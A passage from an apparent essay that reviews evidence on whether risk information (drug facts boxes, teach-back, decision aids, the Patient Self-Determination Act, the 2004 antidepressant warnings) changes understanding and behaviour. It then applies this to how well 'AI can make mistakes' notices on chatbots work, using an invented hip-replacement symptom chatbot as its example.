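Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms in numbers, to make such comparisons easy. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, which shows that people fell asleep after 30 minutes on the drug and after 45 on a sugar pill. Readers can then decide whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth the side effects. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that the two main trials, analysed together, found no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives the rate of brain swelling or bleeding.

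Schwartz and Woloshin tested the boxes in two randomised trials, published in 2009. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, 231 people took part in a trial about heartburn drugs and 219 in one about heart drugs. Participants, all between 35 and 70, received advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual small-print summary or a facts box, and posted back their answers.

In the heartburn trial, one drug was clearly better. Woloshin told WNYC that 68% of people shown the facts box chose it, compared with about 30% of those shown the standard advertisement. In the trial of heart drugs, Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of the facts-box group correctly identified how much the drug Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the control group, only 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

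These differences are very large for one sheet of paper. Some of the improvement probably came from having the benefit figures at all, which drug advertisements often leave out, so the trials do not isolate the effect of the table. The choices were also hypothetical. Still, most people could evidently use a small table of numbers, though designers of AI notices seem to doubt that they can. The hospital could make a similar table for its chatbot, with one column for the chatbot and one for the ward's nurses, showing how many urgent cases out of 100 each misses.

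### Interactive programs and teach-back

Teach-back lets a clinician notice and correct misunderstandings, which a label or table can't do. The clinician asks patients to say in their own words what they have heard, then explains again whatever they missed.

*Interventions to improve patient comprehension in informed consent* (2011) reviewed 44 controlled studies of ways to help patients understand a procedure before consenting to it. Most of the methods worked, especially for knowledge of risks. The reviewers' later update covered 52 newer studies, which compared 60 methods with ordinary consent. Written materials significantly improved comprehension in 6 of 14 cases, and videos and other audiovisual aids did so in 15 of 27. Interactive computer programs did so in 11 of 13, and conversations that included a test or teach-back in 3 of 3.

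The count of three significant results out of three makes the findings look better than they are, because it treats a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and the trials varied a lot. The table gives average scores on each trial's test of understanding, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Patients | Ordinary consent | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients repeat key information before signing | 575, four kinds of surgery | 68% | 71% |
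| Knowledge test, then a nurse telephones to discuss the answers | 100, spinal surgery | 57% | 80% |
| Tablet program with test questions between chapters, about 47 minutes | 288, kidney transplant | 45% | 67% |
| Tablet program with exercises and corrections, 10 to 12 minutes | 151, heart catheter | 62% | 69% |

The largest trial of teach-back found an improvement of three percentage points. In another trial, patients who were about to have spinal injections had to repeat 12 key points without a mistake. They scored 7.4 out of 10 on a later test, while patients who went through ordinary consent scored 5.5. But a third group, who looked at diagrams of the 12 points without repeating them, scored 7.3.

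The nurse's telephone call helped much more. Six months later, the patients who received it still scored 75%, while the others scored 54%. The nurse had each patient's marked test and could concentrate on what that person had got wrong. The best tablet program also showed extra material after each wrong answer and required a correct one before the next chapter. Correcting people's particular mistakes may help more than having them repeat everything, though four trials on different procedures can't prove that.

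Nearly half of the 52 studies had a high risk of bias, and only four looked at whether the results depended on health literacy. In the update, six of the ten written materials that supplemented ordinary consent improved understanding, but none of the four that replaced it did. This is discouraging for anyone who writes notices, because a warning under a chatbot usually doesn't supplement a conversation about the chatbot's limits.

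Results were more encouraging in an emergency department where staff tried teach-back with patients who were going home. Without it, 49% of patients left with some gap in their understanding, compared with 11.9% with it. The most common gap was about when to come back, which is the kind of thing the hospital wants its hip patients to learn about their calves. After an ordinary discharge, 41.3% of patients did not properly understand when to return, compared with 8.1% after teach-back.

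Clinicians often object that they have no time to check understanding. *Health Literacy and Prescribing* estimates that explaining a new medicine, answering questions and asking the patient to explain it back takes about 90 seconds. In the emergency department, the teach-back conversation took 1 minute 39 seconds, while an ordinary discharge interview took 3 minutes 11 seconds. If staff do both, each discharge takes about 50% longer. Tablet programs take longer but use the patient's time instead of the clinician's.

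The physiotherapist who has two minutes to introduce the chatbot could spend them on one limitation and a teach-back question. A company with millions of users can't introduce its chatbot to each of them in person, but the chatbot could ask the question when a user first opens it. Asking before every answer would annoy users, but if it asks only once, people forget. In one of the trials, women who watched a video before a hysterectomy knew more on the day of surgery than those who had not, but six weeks after giving consent, both groups' knowledge had returned to its initial level.

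### Testing whether people understood

There is no standard test of whether people have understood the information they were given. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) found 148 studies that had tried to measure how well people understood research they were asked to join. Some measured recall, others knowledge, and others satisfaction, which is different from understanding. Only three instruments had strong evidence that they gave consistent results and measured what they were meant to.

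One of the three, the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire, takes about 22 minutes. Researchers designed it in The Gambia for people who may not be able to read. An interviewer reads each question aloud in the participant's own language, and the participant answers by speaking or by pointing to a symbol on a screen. The Participatory and Informed Consent measure takes 56 minutes, because a researcher works through a recording or transcript of the whole recruitment conversation. It gives separate marks for how well the recruiter explained each item and how well the participant seemed to understand it, so researchers can tell a bad explanation from a good one that the participant didn't understand. An observer uses the third, the Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool, to rate the conversation. The tool's developers tried it only on scripted scenes with volunteer actors.

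Researchers most often use another instrument, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which participants fill in by themselves in about seven minutes, although Faisal and colleagues rate the evidence for it as low. Even the strong instruments would need adapting for an AI notice, more in their questions than in their methods, because the questions cover things like the right to withdraw from a trial.

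Questions that check understanding should be open, because someone who guesses on a true-or-false quiz gets about half marks. In a Swiss trial about laser eye surgery, both groups averaged 22 out of 25 on such a quiz, which left almost no room for the extra video to improve scores. When Canadian researchers telephoned patients and asked them to recall the risks of carpal tunnel surgery, both groups remembered fewer than two. The operations differed, but an open question is clearly much harder to answer correctly by luck. Questions should also be neutral. "Do you understand?" encourages people to say yes, so it is better to ask something like "What would you do if this happened?", which requires an answer that somebody can mark.

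Asking people to do a task shows more about what they understood than asking them to explain the information, as with the patients who couldn't count out four tablets. Maghroudi and colleagues describe a study of painkiller labels in which interviewers gave each of 87 adults a tray with a slot for every hour of the day and asked them to imagine that it was 8 am and they were in pain. The participants put beads in the tray for the pills they would take, then showed when they would take the next dose and how large it would be. A similar task could test an AI notice. The interviewer would give each person a phone displaying a chatbot's answer and ask them to show what they would do next.

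**Pass marks.** Researchers should choose the pass mark before they see any results. Emanuel and colleagues divided "high" from "low" comprehension at the median score, 11 out of 14. That is reasonable for comparing groups but useless as a safety standard, because roughly half of the participants will fall on each side of the median however well they all understand. An item that matters far more than the rest also needs its own pass mark, because otherwise someone could pass with 13 out of 14 after missing the one question that could save their life.

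The number of people tested also matters. If 14% of all hip patients would misunderstand a warning, there is still about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) that all 20 patients in a test would understand it. A perfect result from 20 patients therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 14%. If 60 patients were tested and all understood the warning, the hospital could rule out a failure rate above about 5%.

Results for people with low literacy should be reported separately because an overall figure can hide them. In the 2009 label study, 61% of all patients understood the "twice daily" type of label, but only 33% of those with low literacy did. Only 55 of the 359 patients were in the low-literacy group, so nearly 85% of all patients could have understood a label that nobody in that group understood.

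Timing also affects what a test is useful for. If people are tested before they consent, researchers can still correct a misunderstanding, but only 12 of the 148 studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed did this. Testing weeks later shows what people remember, which matters more for a warning they may not need until then.

### Rewriting an AI notice

The following notice is invented, like the hospital and its figures. It replaces "AI can make mistakes" on a chatbot that checks symptoms for people who have had a hip replacement:

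> This chatbot can miss a blood clot. If your lower leg hurts or swells, ring the ward straight away, day or night, on the number below. Do this even if the chatbot tells you to wait.

The notice names a failure (a missed clot), a situation (pain or swelling in the lower leg) and an action (ringing the ward). It includes the last sentence because the patient will be reading a confident answer that contradicts the notice. It says "lower leg" because some people may not know the word "calf". It leaves out the 1 in 4 figure because the patient should ring whatever the number is, though the figure could go in a facts box on another page. A careful doctor would want to add chest pain and breathlessness, which can mean that a clot has reached the lungs and which require an ambulance. Those symptoms belong on a separate line with their own action, since more than nine in ten patients misunderstood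 the medicine sticker that packed several things into one sentence.

An interviewer could test the notice with three questions:

1. "What is this notice about? Please tell me in your own words."
2. "It is Saturday evening. Since lunch your calf has felt tight, and your sock has left a deep mark. The chatbot's answer is to put your foot up and see how it is after the weekend. Show me what you would do now."
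3. "Your wound has started to leak, and the chatbot's answer is that this can wait. What does the notice tell you about that answer?"

Patients pass the first question if they mention both the leg and the call, in any words. The second question matters most, and patients pass only if they find the number and say they would ring that evening. This question avoids the words "hurts" and "swells" so that patients have to recognise the situation instead of matching a phrase.

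The third question is meant to show whether the notice misleads patients into thinking that the chatbot must be right about wounds because the notice mentions only legs. They would be wrong, since 6 of the 20 dangerous errors in the hospital's records had nothing to do with calves. If many patients think so, the hospital could add "It can miss other problems too" and test again, though this might bring back the vagueness it was trying to remove.

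The hospital might test 120 patients and give half of them the old line for comparison, because some people would ring about a swollen leg whatever the notice said. It should recruit enough patients with low literacy to report their results separately, and decide beforehand how many of them must pass the second question. Any patient who fails should hear the correct answer before going home.

No published trial appears to have tested explicit wording of this kind, a facts box or teach-back on notices about an AI system's mistakes. Nor does any appear to have reported separately how well people with low literacy understand such notices. The medical results may overstate how well these methods would work for AI notices. A medicine label is on the bottle each time the patient opens it, whereas a hip patient may read the AI notice on his first day at home and need it three weeks later, after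 dozens of good answers about stairs and painkillers.

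## Testing whether informing patients changes what they do

A hip patient can answer every question on the hospital's test correctly and still not ring the ward three weeks later. To find out whether information changes behaviour, researchers have to give it to people and then record what they do. Medical researchers have done this with information about legal rights, prognoses, treatment options and genetic risks. Their results are fairly good evidence of whether informing people changed anything, but much weaker evidence that understanding was the reason.

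### Telling patients about their rights

Since December 1991, the Patient Self-Determination Act has required that patients across the US be told about advance directives. The best known is the living will, in which people say which life-prolonging treatments they would not want if they were dying and unable to communicate. Because the requirement began everywhere at the same time, researchers could compare patients from before and after it.

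A hospital in Jacksonville, Florida, asked patients on admission whether they had a living will or had named someone to make decisions for them, and gave a pamphlet to those who had done neither. For *Effects of the Patient Self-Determination Act on Patient Knowledge and Behavior*, Robinson, DeHaven and Koch (1993) telephoned 188 patients discharged in April or May 1991, before the Act, and 184 discharged in the same months of 1992, after it. The share who said they knew what a living will was rose from 37% to 48%. Among those who knew, the share who had signed one was 14% in the 1991 group and 11% in the 1992 group.

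Those percentages represent ten and nine people, or about 5% of all the patients in each year. These numbers are too small to rule out a rise from 5% to 9%. The study also relied on patients' own reports of whether they knew what a living will was, and fewer than half of the 1992 group remembered receiving any information.

Many of these patients also had little reason to sign. Half were 36 or younger, and many had come to the hospital to give birth. Education, income and race predicted who knew about living wills, but only age predicted who had one. A young patient could have understood the pamphlet fully and still decided not to sign.

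For *Patients' understanding and use of advance directives* (1994), Jacobson, White and colleagues interviewed 302 Salt Lake City hospital patients at their bedsides, 202 before the Act took effect and 100 afterwards. In both periods, more than 90% had heard of the living will. Given seven definitions, 31% of patients chose only the correct one before the Act and 41% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The share who said they had completed a living will was 15% before and 18% after.

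The 48 patients with living wills understood them no better than everyone else, and only 16 of them chose the correct definition of a living will. In Utah at that time, a living will applied only if the patient was terminally ill. The interviewers described someone in an irreversible coma who was not terminally ill and needed tube feeding to survive. Thirty-one of the 48 thought a living will would stop the feeding, and only 9 knew it would not apply.

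These patients had acted on information they misunderstood. Most patients who knew about advance directives had heard of them from the media, so the hospital's leaflet probably didn't persuade them to sign. A researcher who counted only signatures would have recorded a success, even though anyone who signed to avoid years of tube feeding in a coma did not have that protection.

Informal planning increased more than written planning. *How well is the Patient Self-Determination Act working?* reports interviews with 579 patients from five Massachusetts hospitals. After the Act, the share with some kind of plan for their future care rose from 61% to 73%. The share with a written plan rose from 20% to 26%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The share who had talked in general terms about the end of life with the person who would decide for them rose from 62% to 73%, while the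 share who had discussed specific treatments, such as ventilators, stayed at about a third. The Act may have prompted people to raise the subject, but not to discuss the details a relative would need in a crisis.

The nursing home evidence is more favourable to the Act. *Changes in Advance Care Planning in Nursing Homes*, by Teno, Branco and colleagues, compared the records of about 2,000 residents in 1990 with those of about 2,000 others in 1993, from the same 270 homes in ten states. Recorded living wills rose from 4.2% to 13.3%, and documents naming someone to make decisions rose from 7.6% to 19.5%. Orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 31% to 52%, but that increase began about eight months before the Act took effect. An earlier nursing home study cited in the paper also found more recorded advance directives, but no increase in orders against resuscitation.

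The Act may have had more effect in nursing homes because the residents, whose average age was over 80, had more reason to think about dying. But it also required the homes to ask about directives and write down the answers. A home that began asking in 1991 would have recorded living wills signed years earlier. Nobody interviewed the residents for this study, and about half of them had dementia in 1993, so the records can't show how many people signed something new or whether they understood it.

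### Giving doctors the prognosis

In the early 1990s, researchers ran SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, in five US teaching hospitals. They tried a far more intensive way to inform people than a leaflet on admission. The patients were so ill that 47% died within six months. In the first phase, the researchers only observed, and they found that just 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation.

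The second phase was a controlled trial, reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995). The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors to an intervention arm, with 2,652 patients, or a control arm, with 2,152. Doctors in the intervention arm received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and disability two months later. A trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to find out what the patient wanted, explain likely outcomes, and encourage planning and pain control.

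None of the five outcomes improved. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two arms.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Orders against resuscitation, and their timing | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
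| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The second result doesn't rule out a real improvement in what doctors knew. If anything, pain got slightly worse. Even the conversations the nurse was supposed to encourage were hardly more common in the intervention arm, where 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37% of the other patients.

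Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the many explanations for this expensive failure into eleven categories. Critics had suggested, for instance, that doctors ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, that it presented the information badly or began too late, and that ordinary care had little wrong with it. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the categories and concluded that none was enough to explain the failure. Several of them had worked on SUPPORT, so they knew the trial well but were hardly neutral. Several modest problems could also have combined to cause the failure. The eleventh explanation is that SUPPORT relied on a mistaken assumption that better individual decisions would improve the care of dying patients. Lynn and colleagues urged researchers to think harder about that assumption.

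Many patients may also not have wanted these conversations. *Patient preferences for communication with physicians* reports that 23% of 1,832 seriously ill patients in five hospitals had discussed resuscitation with their doctors. Of those who had not, 58% were not interested in doing so.

SUPPORT was not a clean test of whether informing patients works, though it is sometimes taken as proof that it doesn't. The trial gave the prognoses to doctors. A nurse tried to improve patients' understanding, but none of the five outcomes measured this, and most depended on what doctors ordered. For example, a woman might have understood that she had three months to live and wanted to spend them at home. If her doctor never asked what she wanted and she died in intensive care, her case would have counted towards the trial's negative result.

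SUPPORT's data offer weak evidence that patients' beliefs affect their treatment choices. According to CancerNetwork, the cancer patients generally overestimated how long they would live, but those who accepted even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* describes an analysis of 917 of these patients, in which those who were too optimistic often asked for treatments that most doctors would consider futile. Their optimism may have led to those requests, or perhaps people who were determined to fight the disease both asked for more treatment and refused to believe the odds. If beliefs did affect choices, patients didn't need an accurate estimate to choose differently, since a 10% chance was far too low for many of them.

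### Decision aids and what people choose

Decision aids go directly to patients, and researchers have tested them far more often. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, from heart drugs to joint replacement. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by 11.9 points out of 100 and made them 1.94 times as likely to understand the risks accurately. The reviewers have high confidence in both results.

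The aids also made people 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. Only 21 of the trials contributed to this result, and the reviewers have moderate confidence in it. It is the most relevant result for anyone who wants disclosure to help people decide well, because it compares what patients chose with what they cared about. But some researchers count a choice only if the person also passed a knowledge test. An aid can then raise the score by teaching people facts, without changing what they choose.

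Earlier editions of the review reported which options people chose. In the 2014 edition, people who used an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery over more conservative treatment, and 13% less likely to choose a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. In the 2017 edition, which included more trials, the effect on surgery shrank to 14%, with a confidence interval that just reached no effect. The prostate result barely changed. People with diabetes who used an aid were 65% more likely to start a new medicine, though only 447 people took part in those trials. For most other tests and screening, the aids made no difference to people's choices.

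Many patients can change their decisions without changing the total. If ten people drop a planned operation after reading a decision aid and ten others decide to have one, twenty people have chosen differently but the number of operations stays the same. Totals are more informative when nearly everyone should do the same thing, as with a hip patient whose calf is swelling.

What patients do after choosing a treatment also matters. A patient who chooses tablets after using a decision aid may stop taking them a month later. Stacey and colleagues call for more studies of whether people keep to their choices, and *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?*, a summary of their review, describes the existing evidence on this as inadequate.

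### A screening trial with an awkward result

One trial, reported in *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, measured both what adults with little education knew and what they did. In 2008, Smith, Trevena and colleagues recruited 572 people aged 55 to 64 from disadvantaged areas of New South Wales. The researchers posted everyone a kit for collecting stool samples, which a laboratory checks for hidden blood. A third also received the government's standard booklet. The rest received a decision aid consisting of a booklet and DVD that the researchers had designed for people who read with difficulty.

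The aid used diagrams of 1,000 ovals to show how many people die of bowel cancer with and without screening, how many get false alarms, and how many cancers the test misses. It also had a worksheet to help readers decide what mattered to them. The government's booklet stated that regular testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer by up to a third, but did not give the size of that risk.

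Two weeks later, 56% of the people with the aid had adequate knowledge, compared with 19% of those with the standard booklet. Laboratory records show that 59% of the people with the aid returned the test within about three months, compared with 75% of the others. The better-informed group was less likely to do what the health service wanted. A plausible reason is that they had learned how small the benefit was, since ten years of screening prevents only a few deaths per 1,000 people.

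The trial is good evidence that information can change behaviour, because the researchers assigned the information at random and did not rely on people's own reports of what they did. It is weaker evidence that understanding caused the change. Both groups scored almost equally well on the basic ideas, averaging about 3.5 out of 4. On the numbers, people with the aid averaged 2.9 out of 8 and the others 0.6, but the standard booklet left out most of those numbers. The trial therefore compared two different sets of facts, and did not test whether the same facts have more effect when people understand them. The aid also presented screening as a choice, which could have made some readers feel free to skip it even if they had not understood the diagrams.

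A further problem is that 232 of the 341 people who returned a test had already done so when the interviewer telephoned to check their knowledge. For these 232, the researchers measured understanding after the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Smith and colleagues also reported that "informed choices" rose from 12% to 34%. A choice counted as informed if the person had adequate knowledge and acted in line with their attitude to screening. Among people with adequate knowledge, 21 of about 33 (64%) in the standard group and 121 of 200 (about 60%) in the decision aid group acted in line with their attitude. The aid therefore did not bring actions closer to attitudes among these people, and the rise in informed choices came from the rise in knowledge. Any trials in the Cochrane review that scored choices this way would have the same problem.

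The way the trial classified attitudes was also odd. Scores ran from 6 to 30, and the researchers counted anything below the median of 27 as negative, so someone who scored 26 and returned the test counted as acting against their own attitude. A reader responding on the website of The BMJ, which published the trial, called this classification arbitrary and objected to demanding expert numerical knowledge from ordinary people.

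Whether the fall in screening was good depends on the purpose of the disclosure. If the purpose was to prevent as many deaths as possible, the aid failed. A lower rate could be a success if the aid was meant to let people weigh a small benefit against the nuisance and worry of false alarms, though the attitude scores are too crude to show that it was. In *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the trial, Bekker (2010) warned that accepting informed-choice schemes uncritically may do more harm than good.

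Teaching people about screening doesn't always put them off it. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for promoting colorectal cancer screening in Spain* describes a smaller trial of an aid designed to encourage testing. At the larger of two health centres, with 83 patients, knowledge rose, and the share who intended to do the stool test was about 10 percentage points higher with the aid. That difference was no longer significant after a statistical correction, and people who intend to do the test may not complete it. Even so, the two trials suggest that the content of what people learn matters more than the amount.

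### Telling people their genetic risk

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials in which some adults learned their genetic risk of a disease that they could make less likely by changing their behaviour. It found little sign that this information strongly motivated people to change, or that it led them to see the disease as fate and give up. Some researchers had expected the first effect because a result about someone's own DNA is so personal, while others had feared the second.

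Of the smokers who learned their genetic risk, 132 of 1,426 (9%) stopped smoking, compared with 120 of 1,237 (10%) in the comparison groups. Physical activity did not change either. Diets may have improved very slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. One smoking trial reported a large effect, with 11% stopping compared with 5%, but the people who received their genetic results also received four telephone counselling sessions.

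Most of the evidence was low quality. Only 4 of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most trials relied on people to report their own smoking, diet or exercise. Even so, the consistent results for smoking and exercise make a large effect unlikely.

People may respond more when the action is a single medical step. Hollands and colleagues note that, in studies without random assignment, people with a family history of certain cancers had more screening and preventive surgery after genetic testing, especially if they carried a risky gene. But in the one large, well-conducted trial that looked at bowel screening, genetic results made no difference. People who seek out genetic tests may already be more willing to have surgery, which would explain some of the contrast.

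These trials show that even very personal information can fail to change habits. They don't show how much understanding matters, because the review compared what people did, not what they understood. A smoker may misunderstand a genetic result, understand it but think it adds little to the warning on every packet, or take it seriously and still be unable to quit.

### Messages that work without being understood

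The best-known evidence that people can respond to a message without thinking about it is an experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. A stranger asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The stranger gave some people no reason and told others that they were in a rush, which was a real reason. A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which didn't explain why the stranger should go first, since everyone in the queue had to make copies.

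When the stranger had fewer pages than the person at the machine, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When the stranger had more pages, 24%, 24% and 42% agreed. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake, responding to the form of a request without considering its content, but notice that a reason is empty when the favour is larger.

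The well-known part of this result comes from only 30 people. The small request was made to 15 people without a reason and 15 with the empty one, and 9 and 14 of them agreed. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did pay attention to how good the reason was, even when the favour was small. In the original experiment, a polite stranger also made the request in person, whereas a printed notice reaches people without that pressure. The experiment makes it plausible that a warning's form alone could prompt an easy action, but it is poor evidence that a leaflet could get people to do something demanding.

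A warning about antidepressants had much larger effects. In 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent type, to the drugs' labelling. It had combined 24 trials in children and teenagers, in which about 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. None of the participants died by suicide. The FDA asked doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch young patients closely, especially in the first months, but it did not tell them to stop prescribing.

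Using records from 11 US health plans, Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use after the warning fell by 31% among adolescents, relative to the earlier trend. It also fell by 24% among young adults and 15% among older adults, although the original warning concerned neither group. A 2008 study by Elaine Morrato and colleagues found that doctors did not see their young patients any more often after the FDA asked for close monitoring. Many people seem to have taken the warning to mean simply that antidepressants are dangerous.

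Researchers disagree about the consequences of the warnings. Lu and colleagues found more poisonings with psychiatric drugs among young people, which they treated as a sign of suicide attempts, but no change in deaths by suicide. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the strongest studies and concluded that the warnings had led to less treatment for depression and more suicidal behaviour and deaths among the young. The whole country received the warning at once, amid heavy news coverage, so researchers had no unwarned group for comparison. Other causes of suicide were also changing at the time.

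The fall in prescribing is better established than its effect on suicide, but it is also uncertain whether misunderstanding caused the fall. Some doctors may have read the warning carefully and decided that the drugs weren't worth the risk for mildly depressed teenagers, while some parents may have seen only a headline. Nobody tested what any of them had understood. Misunderstanding is the simplest explanation for the fall among older adults, but this is an inference from behaviour.

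### Why a failure doesn't prove that understanding was missing

In Salt Lake City, most patients misunderstood living wills and few had signed one. Better understanding might not have led more of them to sign, because people may stop at any step between receiving information and acting on it.

Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose a hospital gives a pamphlet about living wills to 1,000 patients. Half of them read it, a third of the readers understand it, a quarter of those who understand it think it concerns them, and half of those sign:

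1,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 21 living wills

If every reader understood the pamphlet, the total would be about 63. If the hospital instead kept the wording and gave the pamphlet to 1,000 patients who all saw that it concerned them, the total would be about 83. Improving the poor comprehension in this example would help, but choosing different patients would help more. In Jacksonville, only age predicted who had a living will, which suggests that something similar may have happened there.

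In a study with 184 patients in each group, even the rise from 21 to 63 would mean only about 4 living wills in one group and 12 in the other. The usual statistical test would fail to detect that difference about half the time, so a null result from a study of that size is weak evidence about any step.

People who understood also differ from people who didn't in education, age, health and how much they already cared about the subject. If those who understood were more likely to sign, any of these differences could be the reason.

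A better trial would have three groups. One would receive no information, another the facts in a confusing form, and the third the same facts in a clear form. Researchers would test understanding before anyone had a chance to act, then record what people did. If the confusing version changed behavior compared with no information, even among participants who failed the test, the information would have worked without being understood. If the clear version changed behavior more, understanding would be the likely reason, provided that both groups had read the same amount. None of the studies described here used this design.

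Even without such a trial, the evidence gives a rough answer for medicine. Information can change what people do even when they don't understand it. Patients signed living wills whose legal effect they had misunderstood, and antidepressant prescribing fell among adults whom the warning did not cover. But the change may not be what the person giving the information wanted, or may not help the person receiving it. Understanding doesn't guarantee action either, since people who know that smoking is harmful can still struggle to quit.

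People who act on a warning they have not understood probably change their behaviour too broadly. A hospital could look for this in the calls it gets from hip patients. If patients understand the notice about blood clots, more of those with a painful or swollen lower leg should ring the ward the same day, while calls about stairs and painkillers stay about the same. If the notice has only frightened them, calls about everything will go up, and a patient with a clot might wait longer to get through.

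## Testing whether general warnings change what AI users do

A company that prints "AI can make mistakes" under its chatbot presumably hopes that users will doubt some answers, check them, and avoid acting on the wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle plausible but false answers from AI, and treats these outcomes separately. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person can do without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

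The man who asked about ibuprofen and his blood pressure tablets might doubt the chatbot's answer but take the ibuprofen anyway because the pharmacy is closed. He might check the answer on a website that repeats the same mistake. Or he might reject a correct answer without checking it because he has never liked chatbots. A researcher who recorded only whether he took the ibuprofen would miss most of this.

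All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that they have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies tested one, and the review lists none of the three as having examined verification. ChatGPT users see a notice telling them to check important information, but these studies can't show whether such a notice makes anyone check more.

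General warnings may not make people much more sceptical, because most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already expected AI to make mistakes, and those who used it were about as likely to expect this as those who didn't. There is more room for checking to increase. When respondents described in their own words whether they check results, 25% mentioned comparing them with another source and 18% simply said no. Some had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the tool. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time, and a reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't make checking any quicker.

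### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answers. Some students, chosen at random, saw a prominent warning with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

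Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust. They cite an earlier analysis of advice-taking in which people moved on average 30% of the way from their first answer towards the adviser's, compared with 15% for these students. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from and could not move part of the way, so the 15% is the share who switched. Most studies of advice-taking use numerical answers, which people can adjust partially, so the two figures may not be comparable.

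The trial was also too small to show that the warning has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15% of diagnoses change without a warning, the rate with one could be anywhere from about 8% to about 32%, so the word "fail" in the title is too strong. And because the cases were ambiguous by design, nobody can say whether changing a diagnosis was a mistake. The trial therefore could not have detected whether the warning helped students reject bad advice and accept good advice, which would be a valuable effect.

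The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

A standing disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated quantities from images, with advice from an LLM. On the logic questions, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, without significantly slowing people down. Blanchard and colleagues give a harsher summary of the experiment, writing that the methods it tested "generally failed to improve appropriate reliance". That is true of most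 of the results, but the improvement on the logic questions is the best evidence so far that a general warning can help.

The disclaimer may have worked because of the kind of task. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a person who takes the disclaimer seriously can work through the question again. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually can't work out the answer from the question. Even on the tasks tested, people judged their own choices badly. Their confidence generally rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the LLM than when they had chosen well.

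In other experiments, general warnings changed people's attitudes but little else, or did not change their attitudes either. The review describes a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and tested a disclaimer about its uncertain training data. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

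### A warning about flattery

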